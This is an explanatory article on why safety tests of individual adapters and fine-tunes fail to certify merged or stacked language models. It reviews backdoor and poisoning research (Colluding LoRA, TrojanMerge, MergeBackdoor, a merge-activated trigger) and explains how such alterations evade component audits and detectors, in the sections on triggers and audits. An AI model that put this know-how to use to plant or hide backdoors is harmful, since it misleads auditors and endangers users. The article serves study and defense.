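Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, reveal the parents that the refusal test misses. The altered Mistral models lost 16.0 and 14.4 points, the largest drops in the table. The second Llama 3 parent, whose harmful response rate barely moved, lost 5.3 points. A 16-point drop from the original model should worry an auditor even if the model's refusals look normal, although Li and colleagues consider the losses small enough to avoid suspicion. The adapters in *Colluding LoRA* left no comparable sign, which makes them the stronger demonstration.

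The merged figures are also best cases. Where Li and colleagues did not fix the merge settings in advance, they tried the combinations and kept the most harmful. Changing the settings weakened the effect in several ways:

- At an overall scale of 0.4 instead of 1.0, the Llama 3 merge answered 20% of the requests.
- With weights of 90% and 10% instead of a near-equal mix, the Mistral merge answered 46.9%.
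- When DARE dropped 80% of each task vector's entries, the Llama 3 merge answered 14.2%.

A near-equal mix at full strength is an ordinary choice, so this is little comfort. The harm also occurred across merging methods, with harmful response rates between 74% and 79% for Task Arithmetic, DARE, TIES and a fourth method, averaged over the three families.

Li and colleagues also ran Hammoud and colleagues' safety-aware search on the altered parents. The search gave nearly all the weight to one parent, which they count as a failure of the defense because it yields no balanced merge. A user might still prefer this result, because it is close to a single parent, which answers between 3% and 29% of harmful requests in the table, compared with 72% to 85% for the merge. The lopsided weights are also a useful warning that two apparently good models may be unsafe to merge.

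Adapters for image generators can interact in the same way. In *LoRango* (2026), a matched pair of altered adapters makes changes the user did not request, such as replacing the subject or style. The pair did this in 97.9% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 98.7% from SDXL, a larger model. Each altered adapter alone did so in 2.8% to 4.6% of 3,000 images, and unaltered adapters in none. A tester could measure that small excess only by already knowing which change to look for. The matched pair still had this effect in 87% to 99% of cases with four unrelated adapters also loaded. Tests on two newer image models are preliminary because they used only 20 images per condition.

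These image changes are mostly unwanted but not dangerous in themselves, so *LoRango* adds little about refusals. It does show that behavior specific to a pair of adapters can persist when many others are stacked with them.

### Harm that needs both the combination and a trigger

A plain test of the combined model would have caught everything in *Colluding LoRA* and TrojanMerge, but it would miss the backdoor in *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025). The paper's method, MergeBackdoor, creates parent models that a trigger doesn't affect. Once they are merged, the trigger makes the combined model give a chosen label. *From Purity to Peril* tests the method on an image classifier, the older text model BERT, Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B, using twelve classification tasks such as judging film reviews or labeling news articles.

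The parent models gave the attacker's label to about half of the film reviews containing the trigger, the rate expected from random guessing. A model that ignores the trigger would do the same, because each review is either positive or negative. The merged models gave the attacker's label nearly every time.

The effect appeared under plain averaging, Task Arithmetic, TIES and DARE, and in merges of more than two models. When Wang and colleagues varied the merge settings, the trigger kept working wherever the merged model kept its normal accuracy. A user who tunes a merge for accuracy therefore has no reason to move away from the harmful settings. Detection tools, including some that used extensive knowledge of the method, found nothing abnormal in the parent models.

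MergeBackdoor only makes the merged model output a wrong label, which is far from giving detailed help with a weapon. It also requires the same party to have altered all the parent models, so it would not affect a developer who takes each parent from a different source.

Chen and colleagues removed both limits in October 2026. They altered only one model, presented as a safety specialist, and merged it with ordinary public fine-tunes. They tested the altered model and the merged models on 120 harmful requests from AdvBench, with and without a nonsense trigger phrase. On its own, the altered model answered none of the requests in either condition. The table gives the range of results across Task Arithmetic, TIES and DARE merges with one or two ordinary models.

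| Base model | Altered model alone, with or without trigger | Merged, with trigger | Merged, no trigger | Same merge without the alteration, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 90.8–94.2% | 8.3–17.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 85.8–89.2% | 2.5–4.2% | 0–4.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0% | 93.3–95.8% | 0% | 0% |

The 0% rate comes from 120 requests, so the true rate could be as high as about 2.5%, which is still far below 90%. In a component audit, the altered model would have looked better than the unaltered Llama base, which answered 8.3% of the plain requests and 10.0% of the triggered ones.

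Without the trigger, the Llama merges answered up to 17.5% of the requests (21 of 120), while the same merges with the unaltered base answered 3. An auditor who made the clean merge as a control would have had grounds to look further. The Qwen merges would not have given an auditor those grounds, because they refuse every request without the trigger and answer about 95% of requests with it.

These rates count any answer without refusal wording as harmful, which can overstate harm if a model rambles instead of refusing. That could shift the figures by some percentage points, but it is unlikely to explain a gap between 0% and 90%.

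Chen and colleagues also tested BEAT, a detector that gives each incoming request an anomaly score, on 100 triggered and 100 untriggered harmful requests. By chance, a triggered request would score higher than an untriggered one 50% of the time. The rate was 50% to 57% on the altered models alone and 94% to 100% on the merged models.

The merged model is thus the right place to look, but BEAT doesn't quite offer a way to audit it before release, because it was given the triggered requests. It could filter live traffic, where an attacker has to send the trigger eventually. An auditor working before release has to guess the trigger from an effectively unlimited number of possible phrases.

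### Laboratory demonstrations and public models

Researchers made all of these harmful components themselves. Ding, for instance, ran the experiments offline and did not upload any harmful adapters to a public repository. The results show that such combinations can exist but give no estimate of how many public ones there are.

Some of these cases are more plausible outside a laboratory than others. A triggered behavior in a single adapter requires only one download, and Liu and colleagues counted 4,311 LoRA adapters for just four popular models in May 2025. A harmful pair works only if a user loads both adapters, and stacking was rare in the Alibaba records. An attacker would need some way to get users to combine the pair, so testers could start with adapters whose makers recommend using them together. The one-sided alteration in Chen and colleagues' study needs no particular partner, so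 any merge that includes the altered model could activate it. They sensibly advise developers to take models from established organizations, but this rules out most of the fine-tunes that people merge.

Chen and colleagues also argue that ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce a model that is harmless alone but responds harmfully to a trigger after merging, because only a narrow region of weights has that property. If so, accidental cases should be rare. The argument is geometric, though, and nobody has checked a large sample of public merges for such cases.

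The table sets the three kinds of harm against the tests that might reveal them. A plain test sends harmful requests without any trigger.

| Kind of harm | Tests of each component | Plain tests of the combination | Trigger search on the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered behavior in one component that survives combination | Only if the tester finds the trigger | No | Yes, if the search finds the trigger |
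| Harm from the combination on plain requests | Usually no, though comparison with the originals exposes the TrojanMerge parents | Yes | Yes, and no trigger is needed |
| Harm from the combination only with a trigger | No, even if the tester knows the trigger | No, apart from a small rise in the Llama merges | Yes, if the search finds the trigger |

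## Can tests of the parts certify the whole?

Researchers built the components in those experiments to pass component tests and then cause harm. Most components aren't designed to do this, but even thorough tests of ordinary parts are not, in general, enough to certify the whole. The geometry of a model with two weights shows why, and also gives conditions under which such tests would be enough.

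### Averages and sums in a two-weight model

Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, and behaves safely as long as $xy$ is below 0.2. The base model is at (0, 0). One fine-tune moves $x$ to 1, and another moves $y$ to 1. Both parents have $xy = 0$, so both are safe, and testing them further would not reveal a problem. Averaging them gives (0.5, 0.5), where $xy$ is 0.25, and adding both task vectors at full strength gives (1, 1), where $xy$ is 1. Both merged models exceed the limit.

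The table compares this rule with another one, under which a model is safe as long as $x + y$ is below 1.5.

| Model | Weights | $xy$ (limit 0.2) | $x + y$ (limit 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Parent with changed $x$ | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Parent with changed $y$ | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Average | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25, unsafe | 1 |
| Sum | (1, 1) | 1, unsafe | 2, unsafe |

The safe region under the $x + y$ rule is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two safe points stays inside it. If real safe regions were convex, a plain average of any number of safe parents would be safe. Convexity doesn't guarantee that sums are safe, because the sum of two task vectors lies beyond the line between the parents. It would therefore help more with model soups than with stacked adapters, which people often apply at full strength. TIES can also produce a point off the line. Here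 it would produce (1, 1), because each weight has only one nonzero entry to average.

Real safe regions are not always convex, so averaging safe models can produce an unsafe one. In the MergeBackdoor experiments, a trigger had no effect on the parent models but activated the backdoor in their plain average. Whether safe regions are convex for ordinary models is an open question. The clearest cases of a merge scoring below all its parents used TIES or DARE-TIES, which don't take plain averages, so they could occur even if the safe region were convex.

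### Why a list of approved parts fails

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a similar result for systems that combine capabilities, such as searching for flights or reading a database. Two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is unsafe. A set is safe if no chain of rules leads from it to a forbidden capability, where each rule specifies which capabilities together unlock another.

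The smallest example has three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and a forbidden $f$, and one rule, that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together unlock $f$. Neither an agent with only $u_1$ nor an agent with only $u_2$ can reach $f$, but the two agents together can. Such an example needs a rule with at least two preconditions, because if $u_1$ alone unlocked $f$, the agent with $u_1$ would have failed its own test.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, and security researchers have long known that harmless permissions can add up to a dangerous one. The paper's contribution is to apply the mathematics to AI agents and to report that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks involving several tools contained a rule with more than one precondition. Most such rules are presumably harmless (a price optimizer may need both a flight list and a hotel list), so this figure doesn't measure how common dangerous ones are.

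Only the framework's existence claim carries over to weights, and the two-weight model already proves it directly. The rest of the framework assumes that a system never loses a capability when it gains others, but merging removed most of the grading skill in the Gemma experiment. The framework also treats every subset of a safe set as safe, but a stack containing a safety adapter can be safer than the harmful adapter alone.

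Spera concludes that component checks give no guarantee "regardless of how carefully those components are designed". That is right for checks of each part in isolation. A short program can work out everything a combined system could reach if it has a complete list of the rules, but nobody has such a list for merged weights.

Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that even a perfect test of single agents cannot produce a reliable list of approved ones. Their proof uses agents that exchange secret numbers, but the same argument applies to the real adapters in *Colluding LoRA*. Call the two colluding adapters A and B, and suppose there were a list such that a pair is safe exactly when both of its members are on it. A and B are each safe with an unrelated coding adapter, so both must be on the list. The list then approves A and B together,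 but that pair is harmful.

A list of approved adapters can prevent the harmful pair by leaving out A or B, but this also bans an adapter that is harmless with most other adapters, and whoever makes the list must already know about the pair.

The same paper proves that no program can decide in general whether an agent with tools is safe. An agent might run an arbitrary program and, if that program ever finishes, run a dangerous one. This agent is safe only if the first program never finishes, and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide that for every program. If the agent has limits on time and memory, the problem is solvable but can take far too long. If its context has $n$ entries with $v$ possible values each, a verifier that can only observe the agent's responses may need $v^n + n - 1$ queries, which is about $10^{100}$ for 20 entries and 100,000 values. In the worst case, the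 problem is still hard when the verifier can read the agent's description.

These results have limited relevance to merging. A single answer of limited length is a finite computation, so the halting argument doesn't apply to it. The results also hold for agents with unmerged models, so they give no reason to prefer one kind of audit over the other. Franco and Gershenson claim that complete verification is impossible, not that safe agents are. One of their weaker definitions uses the probability of a dangerous action on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, which is close to what a harmful response rate measures. They point out that this offers little protection against someone who chooses inputs deliberately.

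Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) argue in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that testing models one at a time is inadequate when people can combine safe ones. In the combinations they study, an adversary gives separate models different pieces of a harmful task.

### 50 million pairs

If the parts can't vouch for the whole, the obvious alternative is to test every combination. A library of 10,000 adapters, which is not large by the standards of Hugging Face, contains

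$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} = 49{,}995{,}000 \text{ pairs}$$

and about 167 billion triples. If an automated audit takes one minute, a single machine needs 95 years for the pairs and roughly 317,000 years for the triples. A thousand machines could finish the pairs in five weeks, but the triples would still take three centuries. Testing each adapter at three different strengths multiplies the pairs by 9 and the triples by 27. When someone uploads one more adapter, the auditor has 10,000 new pairs and another 50 million triples to test.

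In Spera's framework, every subset of a safe set is safe, so a clean result for a stack of 100 adapters would clear all 4,950 pairs inside it. Around 10,100 such tests could in theory cover every pair in the library, which is about one test per adapter.

With model weights, a clean test of a large stack doesn't clear the smaller combinations within it, because harmless components can dilute a harmful one, as a second ordinary model did in one of the Llama merges. A stack of 100 adapters might pass only because 98 harmless ones diluted two harmful ones, and a user who loaded just those two would get the full harm.

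The remaining options are to sample live traffic for the combinations people use or, as originally hoped, to find a measurable property of the parts that limits what the whole can do.

### How far the weights can move from a safe parent

Write $h(W)$ for the harmful response rate of a model with weights $W$. Suppose an auditor knew that this rate never changes by more than $L$ for each unit of distance that the weights move:

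$$|h(W') - h(W)| \le L\,\lVert W' - W\rVert$$

Here $L$ limits a slope, whereas in the earlier bound on the average loss it limited a curvature. If a parent has a harmful response rate of 0.02 and the auditor's limit is 0.10, any model within $0.08/L$ of that parent meets the limit.

If two task vectors are perpendicular and each has length 1, the average of the two parents is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.707$ away from each parent. If $L$ is 0.05, the permitted distance is 1.6, so the parents' tests certify that the average has a harmful response rate of at most $0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.707$, or about 0.055. If $L$ is 0.5, the permitted distance is only 0.16, so the tests can't certify the average, although it might still be safe. The tests certify the average only when $L$ is no more than about 0.113.

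The sum of the two task vectors is 1 unit from each parent, so certifying it requires an $L$ of 0.08 or less. Larger stacks are further away. A stack of ten perpendicular adapters of length 1 is 3 units from the model with any one of them alone.

By contrast, an average of ten such fine-tunes lies only 0.32 from the base model, because averaging shrinks each task vector to a tenth of its length. If the base model also has a harmful response rate of 0.02, this average passes even with an $L$ of 0.25. In that case, the base model's audit gives a stronger guarantee about the average than the audits of the ten parents do.

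However, the condition may fail. When a model answers each prompt deterministically, its measured rate changes in jumps. With 400 prompts, one flipped answer changes the rate by 0.0025, however small the weight change that caused it, so no finite $L$ exists. Sampling answers randomly smooths the jumps, but the rate can still change very sharply. In the invented example of the closing reasoning tag, the probability rises by up to 20 percentage points for each 0.01 increase in R1's share, so moving the share by 0.004 could use up the whole margin of 0.08.

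### Certified bounds for a real model

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, get around the jumps by adding noise. Before running the model, they add to every weight a random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average score over many such draws can't change suddenly, because two nearby models share most of their noisy versions. This gives a slope limit of $1/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$ for any network, and also a tighter bound:

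$$s(W') \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(s(W)) - \frac{\lVert W' - W\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the average share of harmful requests that the noisy model handles safely, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve.

They tested Qwen2.5-7B with $\sigma = 0.003$ and established an average safety score of at least 0.9 on AdvBench. The slope limit at that noise level is about 133 per unit, over a thousand times the 0.113 in the toy calculation. Under the tighter bound, the guaranteed score drops from 0.9 to 0.5 after a move of 0.0038. If the noisy model instead started at 0.98 and had to stay above 0.90, matching the harmful response rates of 0.02 and 0.10 used above, the permitted distance would be 0.0023.

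Real adapters are far longer than the permitted distance. The smallest adapter in the merging experiment by Aharon and colleagues has a norm of 1.07, over 460 times that distance, and their mathematics adapter has a norm over 7,000 times that distance. The permitted distance grows in proportion to the noise, but certifying a move of 1.07 would require adding noise of about 1.4 to every weight. Most weights in such models are a few hundredths or less, so the model would no longer be useful.

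Another limitation is that the guarantee covers the noisy version of the model, not the file people download. Chen, Wei and colleagues themselves call it loose. Nobody appears to have published a certified bound for an actual merged language model.

### Safe and dangerous directions

The certified distance is tiny because it has to hold in every direction, and most directions allow much larger changes. Adding noise of 0.01 to each of about 7 billion weights moves the model roughly 840 units in total. At that noise level, Chen, Wei and colleagues established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave Qwen's safety score on AdvBench unchanged. They call this flat area a basin. But when they used an optimizer to search for the worst direction, a short move destroyed every ability they tested, in all three model families.

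*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) found the safety basin with two ways of judging answers and on a separate set of prompts covering 11 prohibited uses, so it is not an artifact of one benchmark. Its size varies, though, and in the later study Mistral's basin was much smaller than those of Llama and Qwen.

The risk of a merge depends on the direction in which its components move the weights. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested three fine-tuning directions on Qwen2.5-7B. The direction toward the developer's own long-context version was about as harmless as random noise. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, gave a narrower and steeper basin. Ten training steps on harmful examples produced a direction along which the model quickly lost its refusals but kept its other skills.

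Other work agrees that the length of a weight change alone is a poor guide to its effect on safety. In *AsFT* (2025), a model's weights could move much farther in the direction of its safety training than in a harmful direction before the model became unsafe. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) describes earlier findings that random changes inside the basin leave safety intact, whereas fine-tuning moves the weights out of it. But *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) warns that quantization or random noise may sometimes be enough to weaken safety behavior, which matters for merges because many people run quantized copies.

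Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an explanation. Close to a well-aligned model, they approximate the damage from a weight change $\Delta$ as

$$u(\Delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F\, \Delta$$

where the matrix $F$ is large in a few directions and close to zero in the rest. A random change spreads itself over billions of directions and barely touches the sensitive few.

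Although their paper is about fine-tuning, the formula has a useful consequence for merging. It describes a bowl, which is convex, so the average of two parents can't be worse than the worse parent. For a stack, the formula implies

$$\sqrt{u(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2)} \le \sqrt{u(\Delta_1)} + \sqrt{u(\Delta_2)}$$

Two adapters that each cause damage of 0.01 can together cause at most 0.04. This limit grows with the square of the number of adapters, so for ten such adapters it is 1.0.

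This gives a guarantee about the whole from measurements of the parts, but only where the approximation holds. The approximation assumes small changes and a perfectly aligned starting model. Damage here means how far the model's answers drift from the aligned model's answers, which is not the same as the rate of harmful responses. The two adapters in *Colluding LoRA* are nearly harmless apart and almost completely harmful together, so either the pair changes the model too much for the approximation to hold, or each adapter alone had already caused more drift than its refusals indicated.

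Springer and colleagues mainly warn against the common argument that fine-tuning on an unrelated task should be safe because its weight change is nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions. They call this "false reassurance". Under the conditions they describe, the training path bends toward the sensitive directions, and early in training the damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time could multiply the damage by 16.

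Merging involves no training, so it can't bend a training path, but each parent contributes whatever changes its own training made. Two task vectors can be perpendicular, as they nearly were in the Gemma merges, and still both point partly in a sensitive direction, so perpendicularity is not reassuring.

### The distance to the safety boundary

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues, who altered a single safety specialist so that merging would activate a trigger, proved the most general form of the margin argument. If a component is safe alone but becomes unsafe when merging shifts its weights by at most $\rho$, its original weights lie within $\rho$ of the boundary between safe and unsafe weights.

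The theorem holds because the straight line from the component to the merged model starts in the safe region and ends outside it. The line must therefore cross the boundary, and no point on it is more than $\rho$ from the start. The theorem also certifies that a component further than $\rho$ from the boundary stays safe under every merge that shifts it by $\rho$ or less. The shift must count every change that merging makes, including shrinking the component's own task vector. In the earlier calculation, $0.08/L$ is a lower limit on the distance to the boundary.

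An auditor can use this only after choosing which inputs define "safe", and the theorem defines it on requests that contain the trigger. In the two-weight example, suppose the model handles plain requests safely while $x$ is below 5 and triggered requests safely while $xy$ is below 0.2. The parent at (1, 0) is 4 units from the boundary for plain requests, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger would certify it for any merge that shifts it by less than 4 units. But the parent is about 0.2 units from the boundary for triggered requests, and averaging it with the other parent shifts it by 0.707.

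An auditor can't solve this by looking for suspiciously short distances, even on known requests. Chen, Wei and colleagues found a dangerous direction close to every model they examined, so searching for the nearest boundary would flag harmless components too. Measuring the distance toward a particular partner would be more informative, but that amounts to building the merge and testing it.

### Contracts between components

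Engineers reuse evidence about parts, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how they could do so for vehicles and drones that include AI models. Each component has a contract that lists what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. Suppose a camera system guarantees positions accurate to half a meter in daylight, and a route planner guarantees no collisions if positions are accurate to one meter. An engineer can check that the two contracts are compatible. If a new camera system later meets the same contract and handles its data in the same way, the complete vehicle "need not necessarily be re-verified".

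An adapter could also have a contract. Its maker might guarantee that it refuses 95% of a given set of harmful requests, assuming one exact base model, a coefficient of 1 and no other adapter. That would accurately describe a component audit, but stacking violates the last assumption, so the guarantee doesn't cover the case the user needs it for. If the contract dropped that assumption, it would be false for both adapters in *Colluding LoRA*. The camera and the planner remain separate after assembly and exchange only positions. Merged adapters have no such interface, because merging adds their changes to the same weights.

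Spera similarly objects that two components can both satisfy their contracts and still produce a forbidden capability together. A contract could prevent this by assuming that no partner has $u_2$, but its writer has to know that $u_1$ and $u_2$ are dangerous together.

Measuring how each part affects ordinary skills gives a reasonable forecast of the merged model's performance, but not a guarantee. Adding up the separate effects of the adapters that Aharon and colleagues merged predicted the loss in mathematics almost exactly on Llama, but predicted about twice the actual loss on Mistral. The Mistral error was on the safe side, but nothing in the method ensures that.

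One kind of contract does survive stacking. The method in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) restricts fine-tuning so that it doesn't change the model's outputs on a chosen set of harmful prompts. Let $X$ hold the numbers that reach a weight matrix when the model processes those prompts. The restriction is $\Delta W X = 0$. The paper applies it to fine-tuning a single model, but the same condition holds for any weighted sum of changes that each satisfy it:

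$$(c_1 \Delta W_1 + c_2 \Delta W_2)X = c_1 \Delta W_1 X + c_2 \Delta W_2 X = 0$$

If every adapter meets the condition at every matrix it changes, every stack of them meets it too, at any coefficients. The stacked model then answers those prompts exactly as the base model does, provided that $X$ also covers the text of the refusals. An auditor could check each adapter once, without testing any pairs.

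This condition covers only the inputs on the list. In the earlier 2×2 example, the adapter with nonzero entry 0.3 contributes nothing for the input (1, 0), so it meets the condition if that is the only input listed, but it changes the output for (1, 1). A jailbreak or an unknown trigger can produce inputs that aren't on the list. In practice the condition also holds only approximately, and the small leftover contributions add up in a large stack.

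TIES and DARE can remove entries that cancel each other out. A row of (0.3, −0.3) gives 0 for the input (1, 1), but if the −0.3 is dropped, the result is 0.3.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide reusable templates for safety cases in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The templates specify what claims to make and what kinds of evidence would support them, so a developer can reuse the form of the argument for a new system. The conclusion is harder to reuse because, as Lee and colleagues note, fine-tuning and changes of setting alter a model's risks, and an outside supplier may update the model without the system owner having any control over it. Test results for adapters could serve as evidence in a safety case, but the developer would still have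 to argue that the results apply to the stack.

Zheng and colleagues put a monitor around the AI model and switch to a simpler, verified controller when the monitor detects a problem, rather than trying to prove that the model itself is safe. The equivalent for a chat model is a filter that checks each answer and substitutes a standard refusal if it finds a problem. Because the filter is separate from the weights, a company can use the same one for every merge.

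A filter's error rate depends on the text it receives. If a merged model mixes reasoning into its answers, as R1T did on some services, a filter tested only on answers without reasoning may miss more of what it should catch. The filter's contract must therefore state what kind of text it assumes, and checking that assumption requires samples from the merged model.

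## Services that choose adapters for each request

Sampling a merged model's answers is easy when a company runs only one merge. A service that holds many adapters can run a different combination for each request, so there may be no single merged model to sample.

### One base model, many adapters

Merging each adapter into its own copy of the base model would take a full model's worth of memory per adapter. Serving programs avoid this by leaving the base weights alone and adding each adapter's contribution during the calculation. At a weight matrix with input $h$, the server computes

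$$y = W_0 h + s\,B(Ah)$$

where $s$ is the adapter's scaling factor. Apart from rounding, this is what a merged matrix would produce, and the second term is cheap because the adapter's matrices are so small.

This lets requests with different adapters share a batch:

1. The server loads the base weights into GPU memory once and keeps the adapters' small matrices in a separate pool.
2. It groups the waiting requests, whichever adapters they name, and multiplies all their inputs by $W_0$ together.
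3. For each request, it fetches that adapter's $A$ and $B$ from the pool and adds the correction to that request's result only.
4. It repeats the multiplication and the correction at every adapted matrix, for every token.

Two users in the same batch might both have the input (1, 1) but use different adapters from the earlier 2×2 example. The base matrix gives both users the same result. The server then adds (0.1, 0.2) to the first user's result and (0.3, 0) to the second's, so they get answers from different models even though they share a base model.

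For the research system S-LoRA, LMSYS (2023) wrote GPU code that fetches adapters of different ranks for one batch. According to its *LoRA Serving* documentation, SGLang uses techniques from S-LoRA and a related system, Punica, and lets the operator cap the number of adapters per batch. In vLLM, a request names an adapter in the field that normally holds the model's name.

Cloud companies sell the same arrangement. On Amazon's cloud, a customer registers an adapter by specifying its base model and file location, and callers then request it by name (AWS, *Fine-tune models with adapter inference components*). AWS's *Amazon SageMaker launches Multi-Adapter Model Inference* (2024) advertised hundreds of adapters behind one address, with the right one loading in milliseconds. AWS will also size and benchmark such a deployment (*Get recommendations for models with LoRA adapters*), but the tests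 cover computing resources and don't check the model's refusals.

Fireworks, another hosting company, lets customers either merge one adapter into the base model at deployment or load many adapters at request time. The earlier comparison of merged and separate adapters showed that the two methods can produce different outputs, so an auditor should test the one the service uses.

### Who may add an adapter to a running server

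An operator of vLLM can list the adapters when the server starts, or turn on a setting that allows loading them while it runs. With that setting on, one web request containing a name and a file path adds an adapter. The developers warn in vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* against using this in production outside "an isolated, fully trusted environment". They explained in an older version of the documentation that users may end up helping to manage the adapters.

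With an optional plugin, users don't need to send a separate loading request. If someone asks for an adapter that the server hasn't loaded, the plugin looks for it in a local folder or in Hugging Face repositories that the operator has approved, and loads it so the server can answer. The developers describe the Hugging Face version as insecure and unsuitable for production.

AWS's instructions for registering adapters don't list the required permissions, so access presumably follows the customer's general account settings. Fireworks' *firectl model load-lora* documents a loading command with an option to make the adapter public.

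Even a trusted operator can invalidate an audit by accident. vLLM can replace an adapter's weights while keeping its name, which is useful during training, when new versions arrive continually. An audit record that identifies the adapter only by name would then describe weights that are no longer in use. Another vLLM setting applies adapters to only some of the matrices they were made for, to improve performance, so the adapter that runs differs from the one its maker tested.

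### Requests that mix adapters

vLLM currently allows one adapter per prompt. With 100 adapters, that leaves 101 models to test, counting the bare base. There is an odd exception for models that handle sound and images, some of which expect a particular adapter whenever a user sends audio. The operator can set a default adapter for each kind of input, but if a request contains two kinds, each with its own default, vLLM applies neither. An auditor who tested audio and images separately would never have seen the model that answers such a request.

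Other programs let a single request combine several adapters. Predibase's *Merging Adapters* describes how callers of LoRAX, an open-source server, can list adapters in a request and set their weights and the merging method, such as TIES or DARE. In llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, each request can set a scale for every adapter. The documentation added with *server : allow using LoRA adapters per-request* gives an example with scales of 0.5 and 1.1. Any adapter the caller leaves out gets a scale of 0.

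The numbers in these requests mean different things in LoRAX and llama.cpp. LoRAX's example uses weights of 2.0, 0.3 and 0.7, but Predibase calls them relative weights in an average, which suggests that LoRAX rescales them to 0.67, 0.10 and 0.23. In llama.cpp, a scale of 1.1 presumably multiplies the adapter by 1.1. LoRAX's documented settings for DARE don't include a random seed, so a caller who saves every setting may still be unable to recreate the merge.

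### A router that scores adapters for each prompt

In these programs the caller chooses the mixture, which requires knowing what the adapters do. An adapter router makes the choice automatically. The method in *LoRA on the Go* does this without any training. It runs each prompt once through the model with every adapter attached and reads the result at a single place, one matrix in the last layer, at the prompt's last token. If $h$ is the input there, the score of adapter $i$ is the length of its contribution, and the coefficients follow from the scores:

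$$s_i = \lVert \Delta W_i\, h \rVert, \qquad c_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in S} s_j}$$

Here $S$ is the set of the 20 adapters with the highest scores. While the server generates the answer, it adds up the contributions of those 20, each multiplied by its coefficient. A second version scores adapters by how concentrated their contribution is instead of by its length.

Suppose a router scores three adapters 6, 3 and 1 and keeps the top two, with coefficients of 0.67 and 0.33. If the next prompt produces scores of 5, 4 and 1, the router keeps the same two adapters but with coefficients of 0.56 and 0.44, which makes a different model.

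The score is based on the idea that an adapter reacts most strongly to inputs like those in its training data. The paper's measurements broadly support this, since adapters for related tasks tend to react to the same datasets. But the score also depends on the adapter's overall size, so doubling its scaling factor doubles its score on every prompt, relevant or not. The router then multiplies a longer contribution by a larger coefficient, so an adapter's influence at the scored matrix grows with the square of its score. In the example with scores of 6 and 3, the weighted contributions have lengths of 4 and 1.

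*LoRA on the Go* includes tests with adapters of different ranks and with badly trained ones. When the pool mixed well-trained and under-trained adapters, 20% of the router's choices were under-trained. The paper does not test adapters with unusually large norms, although Aharon and colleagues found public adapters with norms ranging from 0.02 to 46. This kind of router could give an adapter with a very large norm a large influence on every answer.

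The experiments used 260 adapters for each of three base models, one per language task. The table shows average results for Llama-3.1-8B with the length-based score. The measures differ between rows, but higher is always better.

| Type of task | No adapter | Top-scoring adapter alone | 20 adapters, equal weights | 20 adapters, router's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles | 27.3 | 43.3 | 33.9 | 38.3 |
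| Translation | 24.5 | 23.3 | 25.1 | 25.7 |
| Turning data into text | 46.4 | 40.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 |
| Factual questions | 40.4 | 40.2 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
| Inference between sentences | 34.0 | 35.8 | 33.0 | 35.9 |

The router beat the bare model in every row. The paper claims that merging several adapters consistently beats using the top one, but on the reasoning puzzles the top adapter alone scored five points higher. The last four rows also favor the router, because the pool contains adapters for most of their datasets. The gain on programming tasks that no adapter had seen, from an average of 3.8 to 14.4, is more convincing. Some scores fell despite the higher averages. On a yes-or-no inference test without its own adapter, accuracy dropped from 31.0% to 16.3%.

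With routing, a request took about 2.1 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for the bare model. The delay matters less for long answers because the scoring happens only once.

Other routers send each prompt to a single adapter. *Route, Reuse, Repurpose*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, describes a router that picks the nearest adapter in a learned map of inputs. The router also creates new adapters for unfamiliar inputs, and when the pool is full it repurposes the least-used adapter. An audit of any one adapter can therefore go out of date, since that adapter may later hold a different skill.

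### Adapters that merge on the phone

Phones have room for only a few adapters. An adapter for the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 takes 27 MB, so 40 would take about 1 GB. *K-Merge* (Shenaj, Bohdal and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the phone a fixed number of slots and merging new adapters into them. In Samsung's account of the method, Bohdal and Ozay give the example of a smartphone that receives adapters through updates over several months.

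When an adapter arrives and a slot is free, the phone stores it. When the slots are full, the phone finds the stored adapter with the highest cosine similarity to the new one and merges the two. If the slot already holds a mixture of $n$ adapters, the result is

$$L_{\text{merged}} = \frac{n\,L_{\text{stored}} + L_{\text{new}}}{n+1}$$

When an adapter joins a mixture of three, each of the four thus counts for a quarter. The phone then discards the new adapter's original file. Since the merged adapter must stay the same size, the phone presumably averages the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately, which adds the cross terms described earlier that belong to neither adapter.

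Shenaj and colleagues tested this with 40 adapters, covering five writing tasks in eight languages. With eight slots, the merged adapters kept 83% of the separate adapters' performance on Llama and 90% on a Qwen model. With all 40 merged into a single slot, they kept 63% on Llama and 74% on Qwen. Each merge took less than 0.2 seconds on a server, so a phone would probably need longer.

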